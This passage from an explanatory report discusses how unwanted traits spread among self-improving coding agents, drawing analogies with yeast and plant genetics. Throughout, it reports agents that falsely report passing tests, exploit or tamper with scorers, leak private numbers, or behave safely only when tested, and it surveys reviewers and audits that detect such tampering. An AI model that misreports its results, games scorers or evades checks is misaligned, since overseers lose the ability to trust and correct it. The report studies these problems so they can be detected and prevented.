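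Hereditary stratigraphy stores the history inside the agents instead. Each child copies its parent's list of random numbers and adds a new one. If one agent's list begins 7, 3, 9 and another's begins 7, 3, 4, their lineages separated after the second number. Moreno, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models* that smaller numbers save memory but match by chance more often. Single bits match half the time, and single bytes once in 256. Deleting some old numbers also saves memory, but makes it harder to tell when two lineages separated. The method is meant for simulations spread over many processors, where keeping a central record of every birth is slow.

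Biologists can't watch every cell divide, so they rely on markers. In 2015, Sasha Levy and colleagues published a method for tracking yeast with DNA barcodes, short sequences that are unique to each founding cell and inherited by its descendants. Researchers sequence samples over time and count how common each barcode is. *Distinguishing mutants that resist drugs via different mechanisms by examining fitness tradeoffs* used barcodes of 26 DNA letters to follow about 300,000 lineages in a single flask. A barcode identifies the founder but not the later branches of its family, unless researchers add new barcodes as the population grows. Rezenman, Knafo and colleagues (2023), in *gUMI-BEAR, a modular, unsupervised population barcoding method*, describe existing methods as expensive and labour-intensive.

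For an archive of 80 agents, direct tracking is exact and takes almost no resources. Markers could still be useful when agents move between systems or when a merge combines code from several lineages, especially if each part of the code had its own marker. They would have to survive the proposer's rewriting, as the secret order in Li and colleagues' tables often did.

### What current systems record

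The DGM's archive contains the code changes and test results of every working agent. Zhang and colleagues also published all the language-model outputs from their paper's experiments. Rong He could therefore count failed edits as well as successful ones when analysing those logs.

*Experiment logs*, the documentation for the published *Hyperagents* runs, describes a record with more of the necessary fields. Each generation has a file that gives its parent, every edit since the seed, and whether it can become a parent. Failed children stay in the record. A separate file lists the archive's members after each generation, and the program only adds to it. However, the generation file has room for only one parent and lacks a field for the model version. If an agent fails while producing a child, the program goes back and marks the agent as unfit to be a parent, so the final file doesn't show that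 the agent was eligible earlier.

Some systems that evolve programs keep more of the unsuccessful attempts. ShinkaEvolve, one of the systems that Li and colleagues tested, stores every program it evaluates. *EvoMaestro* (2026) lists code, scores, edits and the model's reasoning among the contents of such databases.

HGM-Dual goes furthest in connecting edits with behaviour. Its record of an edit has five parts:

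- a summary of the edit
- the functions that it added, removed or used
- the change in score
- the change in how often each type of error occurred
- the agent's observed behaviour.

Before the next edit, the proposer receives a summary of these records for the parent's whole lineage. In a comparison on travel planning, 41.0% of edits made with these summaries improved on the parent, compared with 31.3% of edits made without them.

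One of the published records contains a possible passenger, a helper that empties the cart before each shopping task. In the 12 latest cases the cart was already empty, and the log contained no case of the helper deleting anything. The edit that added the helper also added planning checklists, which ran in all 60 observed cases, 37 successes and 23 failures. It's impossible to tell from the record whether the checklists helped, because there were no cases without them.

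HGM-Dual's records also have gaps. Only the best child from each round enters the archive with its record. Much of the behavioural information comes from logging commands that the proposer has to write into the agent's code.

### What no lineage record catches

A family tree can't show the origin of a trait that every agent gets from the shared language model, because no edit introduced it. Changing the model during a run can also create false origins. Suppose the system probes each agent as soon as it is created, and a new model version that often makes up tool results arrives after agent 4 in the example tree. Agents 5 to 9 would all show the behaviour, which would appear to have four separate origins in the tree. The model-version field would expose this mistake, but it doesn't help trace a behaviour the model had from the start.

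Probes also miss behaviour that appears only outside testing. The formula for the number of probes assumes the behaviour is as common in tests as in real use. If an agent invents tool results on real jobs but never on tasks that resemble a benchmark, p is zero in every probe, so no number of probes will find it. *Conditional misalignment* shows that this can happen. Its fine-tuned models seemed safe until a question contained cues from their training.

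Records that agents can alter are unreliable even if no agent means to deceive, because an agent tidying code may remove a logging command. An outside log avoids this problem, but it has limits. Dai and colleagues' log could not show a change to the output of a run's last command, because the harness never sends that output back to the model. The people who run the system could also rewrite the log. To test for this, the researchers compared 708 logged calls with the model provider's own copies, and all of them matched.

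## Experiments that tell a passenger from a driver

In the first run of the example tree, the edit that turned agent 1 into agent 3 added a line that always reports passing tests, and four of the ten agents now have that line. Suppose the same edit also added a better editing tool, and agent 3 solved 30% of the benchmark tasks while agent 1 had solved 20%. The tool or the line may have caused the gain, or agent 3 may have scored higher by chance. A good lineage record narrows the question to one edit, but experiments are needed to find out which explanation is right. Six kinds of experiment are useful, and each can mislead in a different way.

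### Removing the trait

In the simplest test, reversion, the investigator copies agent 3, deletes the line from the copy and runs both versions on the same tasks with the same language model. The investigator should also use a few probes to confirm that the false reports have stopped, because the model may produce some even without the line. If the edited copy scores lower, the line was helping the agent. If the two versions score the same, the line isn't a driver in this agent, and something else must have spread it.

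Deleting the line may lower the score even if the grader never gave credit for the report. For example, another part of the harness might wait for the words "all tests passed" before it submits a solution, so the deletion would leave the agent stuck. The logs of the newly failed tasks would usually show this. An unchanged score is harder to interpret because benchmark scores are noisy.

### How many runs a small effect needs

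If two versions of an agent each attempt 60 tasks and solve about half of them, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.091,

or about nine percentage points. Two identical agents would differ by at least that much in about one comparison out of three. Counting one attempt at one task as a run, each version needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

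runs, where p is the success rate and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a five-point difference at p = 0.5, n is roughly 1,570, or 26 attempts at each of the 60 tasks. For a two-point difference, it is about 9,800.

Comparing the versions task by task reduces the number of runs needed, because some of the variation comes from differences in task difficulty. If agents solve half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.09 instead of 0.25, and about 565 runs per version are enough. An investigator who repeats the same tasks learns little about other tasks, but that hardly matters here, because parents were selected from the archive by their scores on these tasks.

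"No measurable effect" is weak evidence that a trait is neutral. Under the DGM's rule, an agent whose score drops from 50% to 45% loses about a quarter of its weight as a potential parent, yet a comparison on 60 tasks would miss this drop more than nine times out of ten. In Li and colleagues' experiments with hidden marks, one table had no measurable effect, but the interval for its effect ran from −2 to +6 points. Their useful table had an effect of 4.6 points, so the data don't rule out that the first table was just as useful.

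To show that a trait is neutral, an investigator has to decide in advance which effects would be too small to matter and collect enough runs to rule out anything larger. At a 50% success rate, ruling out effects of more than five points in either direction takes about 1,700 runs per version, and lowering that limit to two points takes about 10,700.

Yeast geneticists also have to tell passengers from drivers. Buskirk and colleagues measured 116 hitchhiking mutations and found that about 80% seemed neutral and only about 3% were clearly harmful. But *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* estimates that 88% of all mutations reduce fitness by less than 1%, which most growth tests can't detect. Together, many such mutations could noticeably weaken a cell, and many slightly harmful passengers could likewise weaken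 an agent.

### Transplanting the edit into a clean ancestor

The second test adds the edit to an agent that never had it. Applying it to agent 1 recreates agent 3, so the edit's effect can be measured again. If the new copy also scores about ten points higher than agent 1, the original gain was real. If the gain disappears, agent 3 was probably lucky, and the line may have spread by drift. Applying the edit to the seed agent or agent 2 as well would show whether the gain depends on other code in agent 1.

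A real gain shows that the edit contains a driver, but not which part of the edit is responsible. If the edit brings no gain, the line may still have hitchhiked on a driver from an earlier or later edit in the same lineage, so the investigator has to transplant those edits too.

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses with four methods (*Hyperagents*, GEPA, AHE and A-Evolve). Each method started from two harnesses, MiniSWE and OpenAI's Codex, and worked on two benchmarks, a set of 97 customer-service tasks for a bank and Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 command-line tasks. This produced 16 final agents, and every agent attempted every task eight times. In eight of these agents, the researchers identified two groups of related changes and transplanted each group separately into the seed agent.

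Transplanted code doesn't always fit the agent that receives it. One group of instructions referred to tools that the seed lacked, so Wang and colleagues rewrote the instructions for the seed's command line. The transplant experiment therefore tested an adapted version of the original edit.

A transplant also needs a control, because any added text may affect an agent. The researchers gave each seed a generic reminder to check its tools, verify its results and so on. The reminder hardly changed the MiniSWE agents' scores, but the Codex agents scored 1.7 points lower on the banking tasks and 4.2 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2. Chance may explain part of these drops, but an investigator who deletes a line from a prompt would still do well to replace it with neutral text of the same length.

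### When edits change each other's value

The transplants also showed that the value of a change can depend on what else is in the agent. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved for four of the eight cases.

| Evolved agent | Seed | Seed + group A | Seed + group B | Complete agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hyperagents* on Codex, banking | 30.3 | 37.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 |
| *Hyperagents* on MiniSWE, banking | 27.4 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 32.6 |
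| AHE on MiniSWE, banking | 27.4 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| *Hyperagents* on Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.9 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 72.6 |

If the two groups worked independently, the complete agent's gain would equal the sum of their separate gains. It did with AHE on MiniSWE. With *Hyperagents* on the banking tasks, the complete agent's gain was smaller than the sum by 6.6 points on Codex (interval 0.6 to 12.6) and 6.3 points on MiniSWE (1.2 to 11.7).

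The Codex agent on the banking tasks shows how redundancy between changes can make a reversion test misleading. Group A inserts advice on handling customer-service cases into the task instructions, and group B adds a file of similar advice, so an agent that has one presumably gains little from the other. Deleting group A from the complete agent would lower the score by 0.4 points, and deleting group B would raise it by 0.3. The test would therefore make both groups look like passengers, although each adds more than six points to the seed's score.

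On Terminal-Bench 2, transplants could mislead in the opposite direction. With either group alone, the *Hyperagents* agent scored slightly below the Codex seed, but the complete agent scored 2.7 points above it. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, an investigator who relied only on transplants would have dismissed both halves of a useful improvement.

Hitchhiking mutations are also hard to identify in yeast. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations Causes a Rugged Fitness Landscape* reports testing mutations from evolved cells one at a time. Only one or two per cell were clearly beneficial alone, no matter how many the cell had. The others may have been hitchhikers, or they may have had benefits that were too small to measure or depended on other mutations.

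An edit's value can also change during a run. The false-report line might have been harmless when it spread, but a later edit could have made another tool depend on its output. Deleting the line from the latest agent would then lower the score, making it look like a driver even though it had spread by hitchhiking. A driver can also become redundant when a later edit does the same job better. Whether a trait was a driver depends on its effect while it was spreading, so the investigator should run the reversion test on agent 3, where the line began, as well as on its descendants.

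### Splitting the edit

The third test separates linkage from pleiotropy. The investigator makes two new children of agent 1, one with only the editing tool and one with only the line, and measures each child's score and rate of false reports. If the tool alone produces the ten-point gain and no false reports, the line was a passenger linked to the tool. If the line alone produces the gain, it was a driver. If the agent with only the tool still makes false reports, the tool has both effects, which is pleiotropy.

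The last conclusion is always provisional, because a finer split might separate the two effects. For example, the tool may consist of a search function and a confirmation message, and the message alone might cause the false reports. Rewriting the tool from scratch to do the same job is a stronger test than deleting parts of it.

Splitting doesn't always distinguish pleiotropy from direct selection, since the gain and the behaviour stay together in both cases. To tell them apart, the investigator can leave the agent unchanged and hide the behaviour from the grader. If the agent makes false statements about tests, for instance, the investigator can remove all statements about tests from its output before grading. The gain will disappear if the false statements raised the score, and remain if they were a side effect.

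In *Beneath the Surface*, all 16 final agents solved some tasks that their seeds had never solved in eight attempts, and failed all eight attempts at some tasks that their seeds had solved at least once. Each agent gained between one and 15 tasks and lost between two and ten. One *Hyperagents* agent lost ten tasks, but its success rate per attempt was still 5.2 percentage points higher than its seed's.

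Some of these losses would occur without any evolution. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the same agent, unchanged, made two rounds of eight attempts, it would appear to lose the task about a quarter of the time and to gain it just as often. Other changes were larger. GEPA's MiniSWE agent began to file bank disputes with the wrong date, and its successes on one task fell from seven out of eight attempts to one.

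A real loss can have different causes. The wrong date could come from a stray instruction that arrived alongside a useful one (linkage), or from the useful instruction itself, if it makes the agent faster but less careful (pleiotropy). Only separating the two instructions and testing each on its own can distinguish these causes.

Yeast crosses like those of Lang and colleagues separate all of a lineage's mutations at once, because each offspring inherits a random half of them. In a related method, researchers grow the offspring together for 50 to 80 generations and sequence the survivors' DNA. Mutations that don't affect growth remain in about half of the cells, while helpful ones become more common. *The evolutionary plasticity of chromosome metabolism allows adaptation to constitutive DNA replication stress* treats mutations present in more than 70% of the cells as probable drivers. With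 the same method, *Improved use of a public good selects for the evolution of undifferentiated multicellularity* found 80 probable drivers among 1,521 mutations in twelve evolved clones, although the clones came from a strain that mutated unusually fast.

An investigator could imitate the cross by building many agents, each with a random half of a lineage's edits. Comparing the agents that have a given edit with those that lack it gives the edit's average effect, and every run contributes to the estimate for every edit. About 3,140 runs in total, the number needed to detect a five-point effect in one reversion test, could therefore test every edit in the lineage about as precisely. However, many combinations would fail to load because later edits often change code that earlier ones added.

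### Restarting evolution with and without the trait

A trait that leaves the score unchanged can still affect how well an agent writes children. Wang and colleagues had each of their 16 final agents produce three children by the same procedure. The agents formed four groups, one for each combination of benchmark and harness. In every group, the children that improved most came from an agent other than the highest scorer. Three children per agent is a small sample, but the result is a reason to measure reproduction directly.

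The fourth test therefore restarts evolution from agent 3 many times, half the time with the line and half without it. If the line helps the agents that carry it, runs that start with it should improve more. If the proposer tends to write the line anyway, it should reappear in runs that start without it. A more sensitive version puts both copies of agent 3, with and without the line, in the same archive. If the line has no effect, each copy should supply most of the later agents in about half the runs.

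Each run gives only one result, and an early lucky score can decide it. Detecting that one copy wins 70% of the time instead of 50% takes about 47 runs, and detecting 60% takes about 194. At the original DGM's cost of $22,000 per run, 47 runs would cost about $1 million. Wang and colleagues' runs of 20 generations cost about $720 to $2,370 each, so 47 of them would cost $34,000 to $112,000. At the same prices, a reversion test with 3,140 single-task runs would cost $2,000 to $3,500. Restarts also require the original language model, because a newer one may write different edits.

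Das and colleagues' SEABench allows a broader comparison between evolved agents and their unchanged counterparts. Each of its 48 task sequences had five ordinary tasks, during which an agent could evolve, followed by five safety tests with evolution switched off. Across three models, the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the unchanged agents failed none.

The zero partly reflects the researchers' search for tests with this contrast. Across all the test versions they tried, the evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, but many of these versions also came from the search. The 720 final tests are not 720 independent observations, because they came from only 144 evolution histories, with five tests for each.

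In one SEABench case, an agent had written itself a permanent rule to include full insurance numbers in administrative messages. It later put insurance and bank account numbers into a note telling a friend that dinner might start late. The request asked for these details, but the agent's unevolved counterpart handled it safely. From this comparison, we can attribute the failure to the agent's evolution as a whole. Attributing it to the rule would require an agent that differs from the evolved one only in that rule, as Das and colleagues acknowledge for such cases. A reversion test provides such an agent.

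### Comparing the trait with neutral markers

Content that nobody selects can spread widely in a small archive. The fifth test checks whether the line has spread further than neutral markers, such as a meaningless identifier added to each new agent. A first estimate needs only the record of parents, because a marker that no edit removed would be present in its first carrier and all of that agent's descendants. In the example tree, the nine agents after the seed founded clades of 7, 4, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 members. Two of the nine clades have at least four members, so a marker that began in a random agent would reach at least four carriers 22% of the time, and the line's four carriers are therefore not unusual.

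This comparison can't distinguish linkage from direct selection, because a marker in agent 3 would spread along with the line no matter what made agent 3 successful. A stricter test repeats the run many times and inserts the line and the markers into different, randomly chosen agents. The line should then spread about as far as the markers on average if it has no effect of its own, and further if it is a driver.

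The markers must resemble the trait and be subject to rewrites by the same proposer, because what survived a rewrite in Li and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on both the content and the model. Otherwise, a trait may outlast its markers only because the proposer tends to keep that kind of code.

Their method of collecting rewrites with selection switched off is also an easy way to test for biased mutation. If a proposer adds a false-report line to 20 of 100 clean agents, the line can become common without a driver.

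The shape of the family tree is a poor substitute for markers. In *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024) varied the strength of selection, the number of niches and the barriers between groups in simulated populations. They ran 30 or 50 simulations per condition in two of their models. All three factors changed the shape of the trees, but the researchers conclude that better methods are needed to tell their effects apart. A single archive gives only one tree, and a large clade in it could have any of several causes.

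### Counting origins instead of carriers

In a larger hypothetical archive of 80 agents, 40 carry the false-report line. The carriers solve 40% of the tasks on average and the others 25%, and scores vary by about ten points within each group. A standard statistical test would put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at less than one in a million. The line would seem to raise scores by 15 points, so a developer might keep it or look for a fault in the grader.

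The test assumes 80 independent agents. If all 40 carriers inherited the line from one ancestor, they also inherited that ancestor's editing tool, its log format and everything else in its code, so each of these features has the same correlation with the score. The archive then contains only one independent case of an agent gaining the line.

Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, described this problem for biologists who compare species. In his "worst case", he simulated two traits evolving independently in 40 species, split into two groups of 20 close relatives. The traits were unrelated within each group, but an ordinary test found a significant relationship because the groups had drifted apart in both traits. Felsenstein calculated that the data contained closer to three independent points than to 40.

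His solution was to compare pairs of relatives, because each pair's differences arose independently. An archive makes this easier, since it stores the ancestors that biologists have to infer. The investigator can compare each child with its parent and count only the edits that added or removed the trait. *Inferring Methionine Sulfoxidation and serine Phosphorylation crosstalk from Phylogenetic analyses* describes a similar method by Mark Ridley, which ignores every branch where nothing changed. If the trait arose once and four descendants later lost it, the archive contains five informative comparisons, however many carriers there are.

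Correcting for ancestry doesn't fully solve the problem. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, simulated two unrelated traits that both jumped suddenly on the same branch of a tree. Felsenstein's method often reported a significant relationship between them, and more often when the jump was larger. A new editing tool that raises the score by ten points in one edit is this kind of jump. *The Community Coevolution Model with Application to the Study of Evolutionary Relationships between Genes Based on Phylogenetic Profiles* compared simulated pairs of genes that appeared together once with pairs that appeared together repeatedly. Its test gave significant results for both, but stronger ones for the repeated cases.

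The sixth test is therefore to count how often the trait arose independently and how the score changed each time. If the trait has no effect and children are equally likely to score above or below their parents, a single origin would coincide with an improvement half the time, but six out of six origins would do so only about 1.6% of the time.

Repeated origins are weaker evidence for agents than for species, because a language model may always write the same two things together. If the proposer adds a false-report line whenever it builds an editing tool, every origin of the line will coincide with a gain, even if the tool causes all the gains. Counting origins can therefore expose biased mutation, but finding out which part of an edit raised the score requires testing its parts separately.

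### What each route predicts

The table shows the results to expect if only one of the five routes is at work. In the rows for linkage, drift and biased mutation, the trait itself is neutral.

| Route | Remove the trait | Transplant the edit | Split the edit | Restart with and without the trait | Compare with markers | Count origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct selection | Score falls | Score rises | Gain comes with the trait and disappears if the grader can't see it | Carriers win more often | Spreads further | One or several, each with a gain |
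| Linkage | No change | Score rises if the driver is in the same edit | Gain comes without the trait | No difference | Spreads equally far | Usually one |
| Pleiotropy | Score falls, because the gain goes too | Score rises | Gain and trait stay together, even if the grader can't see the trait | Carriers win more often | Spreads further | One for each time the edit appears |
| Drift | No change | No change | No part brings a gain | No difference | Spreads equally far | Usually one |
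| Biased mutation | No change | No change | No part brings a gain | Trait returns in runs that began without it | More carriers, from new origins | Many |

Linkage and drift give the same result in most columns, so the investigator has to look for a driver, which may mean testing several edits from the same lineage. If none of them improves performance on fresh tests, drift is the more likely explanation, although the tests could have missed a driver with a small effect.

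Cases that combine several routes will not match any single row, and interactions between edits can change the entries in the first three columns from one agent to another.

Counting origins and measuring clades takes almost no compute once the records exist, and sampling 100 rewrites of a clean agent from the proposer takes little. These checks can reveal biased mutation before thousands of benchmark runs are done. Restarts take much more compute, and are worth it mainly when a trait leaves the score unchanged but might affect how well an agent writes its children.

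## Keeping passengers out of the archive

Developers can act before an unwanted trait spreads by changing how the proposer edits agents, which children may reproduce and how the system picks parents. They can also remove the trait after it has spread. No single measure works against all five routes.

| Step | Measure | Works best against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Small, single-purpose changes | Linkage | More children to score |
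| Edit | Rebuilding the driver on a clean ancestor | Linkage | Experiments to locate the driver |
| Admission | A second check on each child | Any behaviour the checker recognises | Useful children rejected |
| Admission | Scorers that agents can't change | Direct selection through tampering | Agents can't repair a faulty scorer |
| Selection | Safety as a separate objective | Linkage and pleiotropy | Extra tests and slower gains |
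| After discovery | Deleting the edit or retiring the clade | Linkage and drift | Retesting or lost improvements |

### Smaller edits

A passenger that arrives in the same edit as a driver gets the driver's advantage from the start. In the earlier example of long and short edits, 17.5% of the edits with a driver also had a stray line. If the proposer wrote only short edits, this would fall to 5%. But then only 2% instead of 6% of edits would contain a driver, so the system would have to score three times as many children for each driver it found.

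Large edits can also damage a run directly. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, had nine language models each improve a simple harness over as many as 20 rounds. Qwen3.6-27B reached a score of 49.7, then began combining changes to the agent's context with changes to the step that verifies answers. One faulty verifier crashed 159 of 160 tasks, and the score fell to 0.3. Repairs raised it only to 45.4. Huang and colleagues recommend testing one mechanism per round, after a small trial run.

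A single-purpose edit may still need several parts. The DGM's check for empty solutions, for example, would have achieved little without the loop that let the agent try again.

In Harmony Harness, Yu and colleagues limit which folders an edit can change. The proposer chooses whether to change tools, skills or control logic, and the system reverts any changes outside the matching folders. An edit that adds a tool therefore can't also add a stray line to the prompts, but the tool itself can still contain one. A child may also go through up to eight such edits before it is scored.

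Harnesses evolved with restricted edits solved 58.3% of unseen tasks correctly and securely, compared with 35.0% for harnesses rewritten as a whole. The paper reports identical results for a variant that lacked feedback from real builds and exploits, so the restrictions may not explain the whole difference. Yu and colleagues did not count passengers in either group.

### Linkage drag and backcrossing

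Plant breeders have a similar problem when they take a useful gene from a wild relative of a crop, because the cross also brings in genes that reduce the crop's fitness. NDSU's lecture notes *Plant Genome Structure* define linkage drag as this loss of fitness.

The usual remedy is repeated backcrossing. Breeders cross the hybrid with the original crop variety, keep offspring that have the useful gene, and cross those with the original variety again. According to *Enhancing backcross programs through increased recombination*, the expected share of donor DNA halves in each generation if breeders don't select for anything else. The first hybrid has 50%, so t backcrosses leave

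(1/2)ᵗ⁺¹,

or 25% after one backcross and 0.8% after six.

Donor genes close to the useful one disappear much more slowly. If recombination separates a harmful gene from the useful one with probability c per generation, the chance that they are still together after t backcrosses is (1 − c)ᵗ. After six backcrosses, the chance is 1.6% for an unlinked gene (c = 50%) and 94% for a close neighbour (c = 1%).

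Breeders can speed this up by using DNA markers on both sides of the useful gene to find plants in which recombination has cut the donor segment. *Marker-assisted backcrossing* explains that this usually takes at least two generations, because cuts on both sides at once are extremely rare. Breeders also need to know exactly where the gene is. In *RFLP analysis of the size of chromosomal segments*, Young and Tanksley measured the donor segments left around Tm-2, a virus-resistance gene from a wild tomato, in several cultivated varieties. According to the lecture notes, the varieties differed greatly in how much wild DNA they had kept.

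An agent developer can skip the repeated crosses and copy the driver's edit straight into an ancestor that lacks the passenger. This single step leaves behind everything the lineage collected in its other edits. Passengers inside the driver's edit remain, much as donor DNA next to the useful gene remains after crossing. To remove them, the developer has to split the edit and find out which part raises the score.

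The transplant also leaves behind small, unmeasured improvements, and the driver may work less well without them. Breeders face a similar problem with backcrossing. *Benefit of Introgression Depends on Level of Genetic Trait Variation* notes that backcrossing makes other favourable donor genes less likely to enter the crop, and that it becomes complicated with several target genes.

Backcrossing can't remove a side effect of the useful gene itself. *Yield and quality evaluations on a pair of processing tomato lines* (1998) compared two nearly identical lines that differed in a related resistance gene, Tm-2a. The lines differed in many traits, but the researchers couldn't determine whether the gene or its neighbours caused the differences. A developer whose rebuilt agent still makes false reports would face the same uncertainty.

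Unused parts of an agent may be worth removing even if they are harmless. The final AIDE² agent contains a rule for avoiding solutions that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over the agent's test runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. They couldn't tell which other parts were unused, and they warn that this complexity can make the agent harder to deploy.

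Removing a neutral passenger leaves the score unchanged, so selection won't do this cleaning and the system has to schedule it. Harmony Harness has an edit type that finds benchmark-specific facts in general-purpose code and moves or replaces them, one component at a time. Adding this edit type improved the best result in both of Yu and colleagues' comparisons, but by only one task out of six each time.

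### A second check before an agent can reproduce

Vesper, a system that evolves programs, has a second AI agent review each candidate after scoring. If the reviewer decides that a program exploits the scoring function, the system bars it from becoming a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sums are about 2.636.

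The reviewer flagged 7.8% of candidates when the stronger of two models wrote the programs, and 16.6% when that model could also consult a database of past attempts. It flagged none of the weaker model's candidates. Without the reviewer, the stronger model's programs reached recorded scores above 10 billion. A program with a score that high would be a likely parent, because Vesper draws 70% of parents from the top fifth by score.

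The scores that Ishibashi and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that the reviewer helped the stronger model. After they removed impossible scores, that model's best sum in the runs without the database was 2.63599, whether or not the reviewer was used. The weaker model's best sum was lower with the reviewer (2.62721) than without it (2.63586), which they attribute to reviews using up part of the fixed budget. Each setting had only two runs, and the paper doesn't report how many legitimate programs the reviewer rejected.

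Vesper's check looks for hacks that were selected directly because they raised the score. A reviewer looking only for such hacks could approve a harmless-looking line that prints false test reports, because the line doesn't exploit the scorer. Developers would have to tell the reviewer which other behaviours to look for.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) measured how well language models can find a broader range of problems. They counted false records, missing data and unauthorised access as tampering, whether or not the change helped the agent. They planted tampering in recorded edits from the DGM, *Hyperagents* and the workflow search AFlow, and paired each planted edit with a harmless one in the same place with the same apparent purpose.

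| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Harmless twins flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

These error rates matter more when tampering is rare. If 50 of 1,000 edits contained tampering, Luna would find about 37 of them and flag about 60 harmless edits, so roughly six in ten rejections would be mistakes. The share of mistakes might be lower in practice, because the researchers designed the harmless twins to resemble tampering.

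When Wang and colleagues ran Luna on the published records, it flagged 63.1% of iterations in the DGM and 73.6% in *Hyperagents*. The final best agents averaged 3.5 and 5.2 flagged changes in their ancestry, respectively, some from the first ten iterations. Many of these flags could be false alarms, and the audit doesn't show which changes raised a score. Still, a rule that excluded every flagged child would have removed most of the agents, including ancestors of the final best agents.

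Strict performance rules have a similar problem. All 16 final agents in *Beneath the Surface* failed some tasks that their seeds had solved, so a rule against losing any solved task would have rejected all of them. Storing rejected children outside the pool of parents would at least let developers restore any that a check had wrongly rejected.

The evidence shown to a reviewer can also affect its judgement. Harmony Harness uses a language model as a reviewer to estimate whether an edit overfits the search tasks. Yu and colleagues show the reviewer the edit and a diagnosis but no logs of the failures, because a reviewer that sees a real failure can justify almost any edit that addresses it. They describe testing the reviewer on 11 kinds of planted overfitting and four kinds of sound edits that look suspicious, but don't report its detection rates.

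### Scorers that agents can't reach

A simpler protection is to keep the scorer where agents can't edit it. In Evo-Bench, the models that improved the harness could read the answers and results for 160 practice tasks, which they needed to diagnose failures. The agents that attempted the tasks ran from a read-only copy of the harness in a fresh workspace, without the answers. The scoring code, task lists and round count stayed in a separate program. Evo-Bench used another 448 tasks only after the harness was final.

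A similar separation could have prevented node 114's shortcut in the DGM's hallucination experiment. Keeping the scorer separate takes little computing time, but it wouldn't stop a stray line from spreading, because such a line doesn't affect the scorer.

A complete barrier can also block useful repairs. In the AIDE² run, one task's hidden scoring script crashed on all its test cases if a single case failed. The final agent included a fix. If the scorer had been sealed, a person would have had to notice the fault or approve the fix.

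### Selecting on several traits

If a behaviour is a side effect of the gain, deleting it also removes the gain, and the developer may do better to include it in selection. Breeders use an equation for correlated traits to predict the results. For two traits, such as an agent's benchmark score and its rate of false reports, it is

Δscore = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δfalse reports = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂.

Each Δ is a trait's expected change in one generation. G₁₁ and G₂₂ measure how much heritable variation each trait has, and G₁₂ measures how much they vary together. β₁ and β₂ are each trait's effect on fitness when the other stays the same.

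If the system ignores false reports, β₂ is zero, but their rate still changes by G₁₂β₁. Suppose the heritable variation has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for the score and 10 for the rate of false reports, with a correlation of 0.5. Then G₁₁ is 25, G₂₂ is 100 and G₁₂ is 25. If each extra point of score brings 10% more children (β₁ = 0.1), both the score and the rate of false reports rise by 2.5 points per generation.

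To keep false reports constant, β₂ must be −0.025, so an agent has 2.5% fewer children for each extra point of false reports. The score then rises by only 1.9 points. In general, holding the second trait constant reduces progress in the first by a fraction r², where r is the heritable correlation between the traits. The reduction is 4% at a correlation of 0.2 but 81% at 0.9.

The equation assumes a large population with many small heritable differences, so it is only a rough guide for an archive of 80 agents. It also does not distinguish linkage from pleiotropy, although merging or splitting edits can weaken a correlation only if it is due to linkage.

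Harmony Harness scores security separately from whether the code works. It keeps several harnesses, each for a different balance between the two goals. A child can replace one of them if it has a smaller value of

max(λ₁(z₁ − f₁), λ₂(z₂ − f₂)),

where f₁ and f₂ are the child's scores for function and security, z₁ and z₂ are the best scores seen so far, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the two goals. Only the larger weighted shortfall counts.

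For example, suppose the best scores so far are 80 for function and 90 for security, and each has a weight of 0.5. A harness that scores 80 for function and 66 for security has a higher average than one that scores 72 for both. But its larger weighted shortfall is 12, compared with 9 for the balanced harness, so Harmony Harness ranks the balanced one higher.

On the 30 search tasks from SecRepoBench, security rose from 56.7% to 93.3%. A version that used a weighted average but was otherwise unchanged reached 73.3%. Another version treated security as a minimum requirement and reached only 60.0%, probably because a harness gained nothing by exceeding the minimum.

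Selection used security scores from the search tasks, so improvement on those tasks could partly reflect overfitting. Yu and colleagues therefore tested the final harness on tasks that had no influence on the search. On tasks with unfamiliar types of crash, it scored 20.0 points higher on security than the original harness, compared with 36.6 points higher on the search tasks. None of the DGM's security gain had carried over.

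Improving security can reduce function. On CWEval, another programming benchmark, an evolved harness scored 15.5 points higher on security than an unevolved one but 2.0 points lower on function. Each candidate also needs a second set of tests, and this approach works only for behaviours developers already know how to measure.

### Removing a passenger that has spread

Once developers identify a passenger, they can delete it from every agent that carries it or retire the clade by barring its members from becoming parents. Deletion keeps the improvements but requires retesting, because later code may depend on the deleted part. Retiring the clade takes almost no work but also loses its drivers.

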